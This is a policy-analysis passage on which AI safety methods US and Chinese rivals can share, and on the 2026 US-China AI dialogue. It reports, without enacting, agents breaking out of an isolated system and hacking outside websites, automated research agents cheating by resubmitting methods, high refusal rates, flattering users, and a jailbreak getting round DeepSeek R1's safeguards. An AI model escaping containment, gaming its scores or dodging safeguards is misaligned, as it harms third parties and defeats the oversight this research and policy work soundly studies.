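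A rival is therefore most likely to use methods with little or no tax, so these are the most worthwhile to share. How much capability they add depends on what the rival was doing before. A company that already accepts a five-point capability loss for safety would regain those points by switching to a method with no loss, while one that had skipped safety training would get a safer model but no added capability. In this respect, at least, helping a careless rival is less risky for the leader than helping a careful one.

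### Training from human feedback

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls training on people's ratings the foundational alignment technique of the current era and notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said they use it or have used it.

Sharing a technique that trains models to be helpful and to avoid insulting customers gives the rival a better product. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that this makes the technique commercially valuable. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which the same training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

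Because the basic method is public, a company that shared its version would reveal only what it has kept secret, such as its instructions to raters, the ratings themselves and its adjustments for very large models. A rival would probably need help from experienced engineers to use these. The secret parts probably also improve the product most, so a company has little reason to give them to a competitor for the sake of safety.

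According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, people can also remove this kind of safety training fairly easily, for example by training the model a little more. Some Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so users could remove the protection themselves.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers might, for example, look for signs that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. One of their tools, a probe, is a small program that detects a particular concept in the model's internal activity. Developers could in principle use it to find deception that the model's answers do not reveal.

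Probes can also improve training. Open-ended work, such as a long essay, is hard to grade because no simple program can mark it and using another AI model as the judge is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to supply the grades. A rival who learns to read a model's internal workings may therefore find a cheaper way to train it.

Chinese researchers are already working on interpretability. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a system that separates a model's internal activity into features people can understand, then uses those features to score the model's answers. It did better than ordinary scoring models on a range of alignment tasks, and developers could adjust the weight of individual features. A Chinese state science programme funded the work, and the University of Science and Technology of China supplied the computing. The basic tool,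 the sparse autoencoder, was already in the published literature, so skilled researchers seem able to use and extend these methods from papers alone.

Sharing interpretability tools reveals little about the giver's own models, unless the giver also shares what it found inside them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that people could use the tools to make models better at deceiving or to remove their safeguards. Much interpretability research does not need the newest models, so a leading company could use older or public ones to work on it with a rival. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, an analysis of published safety papers, gave interpretability a median score of 2 for dependence on AI capability, against 3 for evaluations.

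### Dangerous-capability evaluations

These tests try to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm beyond what that person could already do with a search engine and published documents. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls this added help "harmful capability uplift" and finds few experiments that measure it. Company policies use similar but vague language. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, while Anthropic asks whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction.

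*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the route to an attack to a ladder. Each attacker starts with some rungs in place, and the model adds others. A good dangerous-capability test measures whether the model supplies the rungs a particular attacker lacks, while an ordinary test counts the tasks it can complete.

Testing a model can indirectly make it more capable. To find the limit of a model's ability, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can then improve it for everyone. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and later became part of the built-in instructions of some reasoning models. A developer who wants a dangerous model can also use a test score as a target. One respondent to *Expert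 Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, thought that the dual-use advances enabled by research into predicting new capabilities could offset its safety benefits.

The test questions are the most sensitive part to share. A good set of questions about biological weapons shows which steps the giver's experts think are hardest, and that would help a weapon-maker. The testing procedures are much less sensitive, and the giver can describe them in a paper.

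### An illustration: two rivals compare their tests

Suppose A and B are AI developers in rival countries, and each wants to know whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Each company recruits volunteers with no training in biology and gives them a harmless exercise that calls for similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. The company measures how much the model raises the share of volunteers who succeed. Company A has 30 people in each group and will restrict its model if the share rises by 15 percentage points. Company B has 300 in each group and will restrict its model if the share rises by 5 points.

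The companies exchange these procedures and thresholds but not the exercise or any questions. A learns that if 20 per cent of people succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it, A would release a model that B would restrict. A also learns that its groups are too small, because the difference is nine people against six, which could easily be luck. By the usual statistical standard, a test with groups this small would detect a real rise of that size only about one time in seven. A would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

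A enlarges its groups. It then gives B a short list of the general skills its exercise covers, such as finding information and planning a piece of work, and asks whether the test misses anything. B replies only "yes", without saying which skill is missing, so A's own experts have to look for it. This is the negative guidance that the French and Americans discussed for warheads, applied to a test.

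Repeated answers would reveal more, as they could have with the French warhead designs, so the companies could allow one answer a year. They should also limit the list to general skills, leaving out the stages of making a weapon, so that a "yes" reveals a gap in the test without pointing to one of those stages.

B has good reason to answer honestly, since someone could use A's model to attack B's country. B might falsely say "yes", but that would waste only a few weeks of A's experts' work. The greater weakness is that neither company learns whether the other's questions are good. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure environments that let testers run an evaluation while keeping the test data private. If these work well, A could run its questions on B's model without B seeing them, though B would have to trust the environment.

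### Misuse filters

A misuse filter is a separate program that reads users' requests to a model, and often the model's answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. It does not make the model more capable, though a company that trusts its filter may release a powerful model sooner.

The details of a filter are sensitive. An attacker with a copy can try thousands of disguised requests in private until one gets through, and developers may have trained the filter on examples that are dangerous in themselves. A developer can safely describe the principle in a paper and let the rival train its own filter. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could also cooperate on testing filters and other supervision systems, which seems to carry less risk than testing the models directly.

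Both governments have an interest in this, because terrorists and criminals could use either country's models against both. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, discusses this threat. But a filter works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who has downloaded the model can leave the filter out.

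### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies protect weights with encryption, restricted access and secure hardware. Sharing these methods would not make a rival's model more capable, but it would help the rival keep any lead it has by making the model harder to steal, including for spies from the country that shared them.

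American officials would find it particularly awkward to share methods for guarding model weights. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on relations with China that China may want to steal weights, algorithms or tacit knowledge about training. An American engineer who explained how a company guards its weights might help China steal them.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals share only general standards for protecting AI models from theft and keep each company's actual defences secret. Countries have done this with encryption, agreeing on international standards while building their own secure systems. A shared standard would still help both sides guard against theft by third parties, because a stolen Chinese model could harm Americans as easily as a stolen American one. The standard can be shared as a written document, but even a written description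 of the defences themselves would reveal too much.

### Verification tools

Some tools could let a developer prove a claim without revealing everything behind it, for example that it trained a model on a particular set of data or used no more than a certain amount of computing power. Others mark AI-generated pictures and text so that people can recognise them. Both kinds add little to a rival's capability, and they could make agreements between rivals easier to check.

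A tool that measures computing power must work with particular chips in particular buildings, so its designers may learn how the rival's hardware works and an inspector may see how the rival guards its data centres. Some proposed devices would avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on the details of the chip.

Each side needs to inspect the tool closely or help build it, because it will suspect a backdoor if it only receives a paper. The methods are also immature. Engineers have used mathematical proofs to check ordinary software for decades, but Bucknall and colleagues call the versions for AI severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models.

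### Incident reports

An incident report describes what went wrong, how it happened and what the developer did about it. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss what companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an incident and then on who should receive which details. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes talks between the two countries on the subject.

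An incident report gives a rival no method for building a better model, but it can reveal what the reporting company's models can do, which IAPS calls "unintended capabilities disclosure". For example, a report that agents had broken out of a supposedly isolated system, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, shows a rival how good those agents are at hacking. A report may also describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. Delaying publication briefly would reduce that danger but make the warning less useful to other companies with the same weakness.

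The table compares the seven methods. The judgements are rough, because a company can share any of them in more or less detail.

| Method | What the rival gains in capability | What the giver exposes | Is a paper enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | A more useful product, with some loss of other skills | Ratings, instructions to raters, adjustments for large models | For the basic method only |
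| Interpretability | Cheaper training signals, sometimes more efficient designs | Little, unless it shows its own model's workings | Mostly |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Ways to get the best out of a model, and a score to aim for | Weapon or hacking knowledge in the questions | For procedures and thresholds |
| Misuse filters | Almost nothing, but perhaps an earlier release | Ways around the filter, dangerous training examples | For the principle, if the rival trains its own |
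| Protection of model weights | Nothing directly, but a safer lead | Weak points in its own defences | For general standards |
| Verification tools | Almost nothing | Details of chips and data centres | No, both sides must inspect or build them |
| Incident reports | Hints about what the giver's models can do | Faults it has not yet repaired | Yes |

RAND's advice best fits the bottom row, and its concern about capability best fits the top three. But those three rows also contain the methods that do most to find or correct bad behaviour in the model itself. A policy of not sharing them would protect the giver's secrets but leave most of the rival's alignment problem unsolved.

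### When an AI system finds the method

So far, safety technology has been shared by teams of people who can write down what they know. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported that AI agents can find alignment methods with little human help. It is unclear whether a company could share such a method without also sharing the model that found it.

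The automated researchers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each group worked on one kind of failure, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs to flatter them. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

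The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' methods had to improve the model's scores on three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve even one of those scores got zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

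The agents found methods that worked for all ten kinds of failure. The improvements held on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude's best method against deception did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, although the average human proposal did far worse than either.

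The experiment's rules barred the agents from training a model on answers from Claude or any larger model. Most of their methods used the small model's own answers, which the agents' programs sorted or altered. A company could therefore share one of these methods with a rival without sharing Claude or anything Claude had written for the model to imitate.

The methods also work on Chinese models. Three of the ten experiments used a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a longer trial, agents spent a week improving two much larger Chinese models and reduced all ten failures together. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents so that others can use it to align their own models.

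These methods may be easier to pass on than a human team's. Another AI model checked each short paper against the code and rejected it if the agent had left out a detail needed to repeat the work. In Jeffrey Ding's terms, the agents had to turn their tacit knowledge into written instructions. Nobody has shown that a rival's engineers could use the papers without help, but the usual reason for needing personal contact, that some knowledge isn't written down, is weaker here.

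The answer changes when the rival builds its next model. That model may fail in ways the old methods do not correct, and the rival would then want the automated researcher as well as its past results. The rival could run the published software with its own best model, but it is unknown how well a Chinese model would do in Claude's place. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an earlier study with public code, and the study by Chen and colleagues both come from Anthropic's research programme.

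One experiment suggests that the rival might not need the strongest model. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. If a weaker model can do this for a stronger one, a Chinese company near the frontier could perhaps do it alone. But the test covered only the ten failures, and outsiders cannot repeat it because they do not have the early version of Opus.

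Sharing the automated researcher itself would help a rival much more than sharing anything in the table. A model that can run hundreds of training experiments to make another model safer can probably also run them to make it more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated research could speed up both safety and capabilities work, and that safety may benefit less because it is harder to measure.

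The giver could instead run the search for the rival and keep its own model. The rival would have to give the agents a model to work on, and might refuse, as Pakistan refused to describe its warheads. But the methods the agents found worked on models several times larger than those they had practised on, so the rival could send a small model and apply the result to its large one. American engineers similarly needed only a few measurements for the Russian plutonium containers.

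The rival would still have to decide whether to trust the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving a developer falsely confident that its model is safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure, which makes such errors less likely but leaves out failures nobody knows how to test for. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. A rival that received only the finished method would have to trust Anthropic's monitoring to have caught any cheating, or repeat the tests on its own models.

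## What safety knowledge do rival AI companies and governments already exchange?

AI companies pass safety knowledge to competitors mainly by publishing it, though a few have also tested each other's models. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The American side also expects the two countries to compare ways of testing new models.

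### What competitors publish

Most chatbot developers have built on training from human feedback, an alignment method that came partly from two rivals working together. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one, and the robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. Other companies later used the same idea to train language models.

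Anthropic published a variation called constitutional AI in 2022. The developer writes principles, and the model uses them to criticise and grade answers, which replaces many of the human ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and have given up copyright in them. A competitor may copy the text but would still have to work out how to make a model follow it.

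Some testing tools are also free, and developers anywhere, including China, can download them without asking permission. The British government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models, in 2024. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which uses one AI model to test another in simulated conversations and a third to grade the results. Anthropic tried it on 14 models, including its competitors'.

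### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each company used the other's models through the ordinary paid developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more things up. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most simulated situations, but that the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users by agreeing with their false beliefs.

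The exchange resembled the one in which Sandia and VNIIA, the Moscow weapon institute, tested each other's monitoring systems, but the companies disclosed less. Neither shared its model's weights or explained how it had trained the model. They learned where their own tests had gaps, since a rival's tests could find faults that a developer had not thought to look for.

The two companies were in a dispute at almost the same time. *Wired* reported at the beginning of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff had broken its commercial terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. Companies can apparently continue safety testing during a commercial dispute, but one episode between two firms in the same city is weak evidence about rivals in different countries.

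### Warnings and a research agenda

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from outsiders and worrying new abilities. Members do not publish most of what they share, which lets them warn a competitor about a flaw before criminals hear of it, but outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

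No Chinese company belongs to the Forum. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it in 2026 to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. The Forum therefore helps American rivals trust each other partly because they have a common competitor.

Chinese and American researchers worked together on the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting in April 2025. Its more than 100 contributors included people from American AI companies and Chinese universities. They sorted the research they thought mattered into three areas: measuring a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release. They also identified subjects on which competitors have reasons to cooperate, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

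The document gives a Chinese researcher a fair idea of which problems Western colleagues think are important. It contains no methods that could be applied directly to a model, and it binds nobody. Its signatories took part as individuals, so it does not commit their employers to share anything.

### What Chinese developers take from Western research

The best evidence that Chinese developers use published Western methods comes from their own papers. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, wrote in its December 2024 report on its V3 model that it had used constitutional AI, with the model's own votes as feedback, and that this significantly improved the model's performance on tasks without a single right answer. A safety method that an American company published therefore reached a Chinese competitor and also improved its product, which is the effect that RAND worried about.

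DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 reasoning model also reported results on public safety tests. It used six, one of them based on hostile prompts that Anthropic had collected. The paper described the system that checks conversations on DeepSeek's own service, including the instructions for the model that reviews them. Its publication gave Western developers access to these details.

A company can adopt a safety method without using it well. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and reported that R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its training, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The agency ran downloaded copies of the model without DeepSeek's checking system, and as an American agency it had some interest in finding that Chinese models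 were worse, but the gap is very large. DeepSeek may have lacked know-how that the papers leave out, or it may have put less effort into safety.

### What companies keep private

Companies rarely publish the data they use to train a model to behave, or how they combine several methods in one training run. They also hold back the questions in their most dangerous tests and most of their failed experiments. Some of this secrecy protects the public, as with questions about biological weapons. But when a company doesn't disclose a failed experiment, a competitor may waste months repeating it, or adopt a method that its inventor has quietly abandoned.

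Companies' safety and commercial motives for withholding information can be hard to separate. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The next year, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to keep such reasoning readable, because it lets people notice when a model is planning something harmful. But outsiders still could not see the full reasoning of OpenAI's best models, which they needed to study this kind of monitoring on them.

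### What American export law allows

A company that wants to share more than it publishes has to consider export law, mainly the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. These do not cover published information or fundamental research. Fundamental research here means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, provided the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

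An American engineer can therefore send a published alignment paper to a Chinese developer. She can also discuss unfinished work with a Chinese colleague if it is fundamental research that she intends to publish. If her employer decides to keep the result secret, the exemption from export controls no longer applies.

Whether unpublished know-how needs an export licence depends on the subject and the recipient. The US Commerce Department lists sensitive technologies, including many used to make advanced chips, but the list has had no general entry for methods of training language models. Unlisted know-how can usually go to China without a licence. Under the regulations, a conversation or a look at someone's screen can count as an export, and sharing know-how with a Chinese citizen in California can count as exporting it to China.

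The recipient matters because exporters need a licence to send practically anything the regulations cover to a foreign organisation on the Entity List. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Chinese developer that had signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul the previous May alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted Western and Chinese scientists a year earlier for a meeting on the dangers of advanced AI. Although both had shown an interest in AI safety, an American company would need a licence to give either of them an unpublished safety method. Both may still read anything the company publishes.

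In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would drop them. China's list of export-restricted technologies has included some kinds of AI since 2020, so a Chinese company might need the government's permission before sharing a safety method abroad.

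These rules are much looser than the Atomic Energy Act. They leave the choice largely to the company and favour publication over private help. That is reasonable if a paper is enough for the receiver, but less helpful if the receiver needs to talk to an engineer, because the law makes that conversation riskier than publishing.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Governments have mostly talked to each other about the risks of AI, not methods for making it safer. Officials from the United States and China held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (*US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence*). Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks the previous November. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

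That November the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in similar words in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was narrow, and neither side could check that the other was keeping it, but it set a specific limit.

The subject came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced it, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. By July, officials were planning talks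 for September, with Bessent leading the American side, and Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, called them the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency.

### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first session of the AI dialogue during trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. The Chinese Commerce Ministry describes the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The week before Xi's state visit ended, American officials had also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

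When the visit ended on 25 September, the U.S. and China each published their own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both. The texts provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for incidents.

The U.S. and Chinese texts differ on the new body's name and the date of the next exchange. The White House called the body the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese text called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and put the exchange "in November", as did state news agency Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign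 ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but continued to use "artificial intelligence".

The dispute about the name probably matters little, because the obligations are the same under either one. A more serious weakness is that neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

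### What counts as an incident?

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials would see an attack from American addresses and need to know quickly whether the American government ordered it. In a similar case, OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into third-party websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

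An alert channel would help only if the American government learned of an incident in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An American official who called Beijing before then could not have explained what was happening. The channel would therefore depend on companies first detecting incidents and reporting them to their own government.

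Chinese commentators wanted firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that officials had left the details for November because they were short of time in September. It suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. Bessent's own list of possible subjects included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or criminals, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

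Chinese and American experts had been working on definitions of AI risks outside government. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting in Dubai, part of an unofficial dialogue that the Tsinghua University centre helps to run. More than 30 people discussed how to sort AI risks into levels and what each side meant by "loss of control". Their work could save officials time but does not commit them to anything.

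### Bessent's statement on testing

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to his prepared text, the Americans expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he presented these exchanges as part of the dialogue that the Shenzhen meeting would advance.

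This was the clearest sign yet that the governments might discuss how to make AI safer as well as how to report accidents. Comparing written testing procedures is also among the safer kinds of exchange. But Bessent was describing what the Americans expected. The Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings cover risks, benefits and human control, but not testing.

The phrase "best practices" could also mean different things in the two countries. American companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. Chinese rules already require a company to assess a chatbot before offering it to the public, and much of that assessment checks for content the government considers politically harmful. The officials could still learn from each other about tests for hacking or biological weapons, where both countries fear the same misuse.

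Comparing practices would not oblige anyone to follow them. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued on 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on those requirements would be much harder, since Trump has repeatedly opposed rules he thinks would slow American companies.

### The Shenzhen meeting

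Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the official Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

Trump gave the American account in interviews. He told NBC the same day that both leaders thought it good to put at least some minimum limits on AI. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that they would work together on moderate safety regulations. At the White House the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

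Bessent was more specific on CNBC on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

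If China accepted that, the commitment would go well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of what human involvement would mean in practice, since one officer might approve a whole operation or a commander might have to confirm each strike. A promise that allowed a single approval for a whole operation would change very little.

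The table sorts the commitments by how each government recorded them.

| Subject | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | White House text, September | Government text, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House text, September | Government text, September |
| AI under human control | Remarks by officials | Government account, November |
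| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | None known |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Bessent on television, 20 November | None known |
| Moderate regulation, "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to the press | None known |

Only the first two rows record agreements that both governments put in writing, and those agreements are about holding talks. The statements in the other rows can still be useful. Officials can cite their president's promise of joint guardrails when they ask for money or permission, and a Chinese negotiator could quote Bessent's words back to the Americans if they refused to discuss testing.

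### After Shenzhen

The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November but were still settling the agenda and who would attend. By early December, neither government was known to have published any results from it.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. They seemed likely to spend much of it finishing a tariff deal and deciding what to do about their trade truce. AI might also come up, but officials had announced no new AI agreement for Miami.

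The American and Chinese armed forces also met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that they were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that disagreement inside the American government had slowed it. If officials struggle to write an agreement on a subject where both countries have decades of experience, an agreement on AI systems that neither side fully understands is likely to take longer.

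### Pressure the other way

On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, effective 19 November, the day the presidents met. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, so the new rule required licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States were exempt.

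China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and, on the day of the summit, said it firmly opposed the recent American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. The Chinese account of the summit left out the chips. Both governments seem to have wanted to keep the dispute away from the leaders, which may also have protected the AI talks. But the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations and led by the same people, so a serious quarrel over chips could stop both.

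Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a spring 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also accused Chinese entities of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The method at issue is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

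Distillation could pass on some good behaviour, since a model that learns from Claude's answers may also learn when to refuse. Anthropic argued that the copies were likely to lack its safeguards, because a company that wants Claude's programming skills will collect answers about programming. Anthropic had commercial reasons to make the charge, but the worry is plausible. The more immediate effect is a loss of trust, because an American company that believes a Chinese one is copying its product will be reluctant to let its engineers explain how they train models.

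On the day he praised the military understanding, Bessent also told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That was wrong, because an American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The claim also makes cooperation harder to defend at home. If the danger comes only from Chinese models, American officials have a reason to want those models made safer, but little reason to think their own companies have anything to learn.

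Trump's opposition to international rules is another limit. He told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, and in July 2026 it launched its own international AI organisation, which soon had 37 members. Days before the summit, the American-led group Pax Silica issued a declaration on securing its members' supply of AI technology. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares the two groups to Cold War alliances, though it notes that some countries belong to both.

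The two governments could still reach an agreement on their own, which is what Trump says he wants. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the talks, but that a treaty was very unlikely. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that clearly overtook the American ones could make Washington less willing to share safety practices, even though American officials would then have more reason to care how safe Chinese models were.

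### Has any method changed hands?

The American and Chinese governments are not known to have shared any technical safety method with each other. The officials who met in September may have described one in private, but neither side has announced it. In 1962 John McNaughton could at least tell Soviet officials that a coded switch existed and what it was for, whereas the public statements of 2026 name no test or tool.

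The Americans would first have to decide what they could offer. Most of the best testing methods belong to companies, but the government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and some of their work is already public. By publishing its report on DeepSeek, the agency showed the company and the Chinese government in some detail how it had tested the models and where they had failed. The agency could next send its Chinese counterparts such a report before publishing it, and ask for their report on an American model.

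The American side would also have to decide whom to send it to. In February 2025, Chinese research institutes jointly formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in such work abroad. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, described the reverse problem to CNA after the summit. She thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because it had exposed a fight inside the American government, and the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to".
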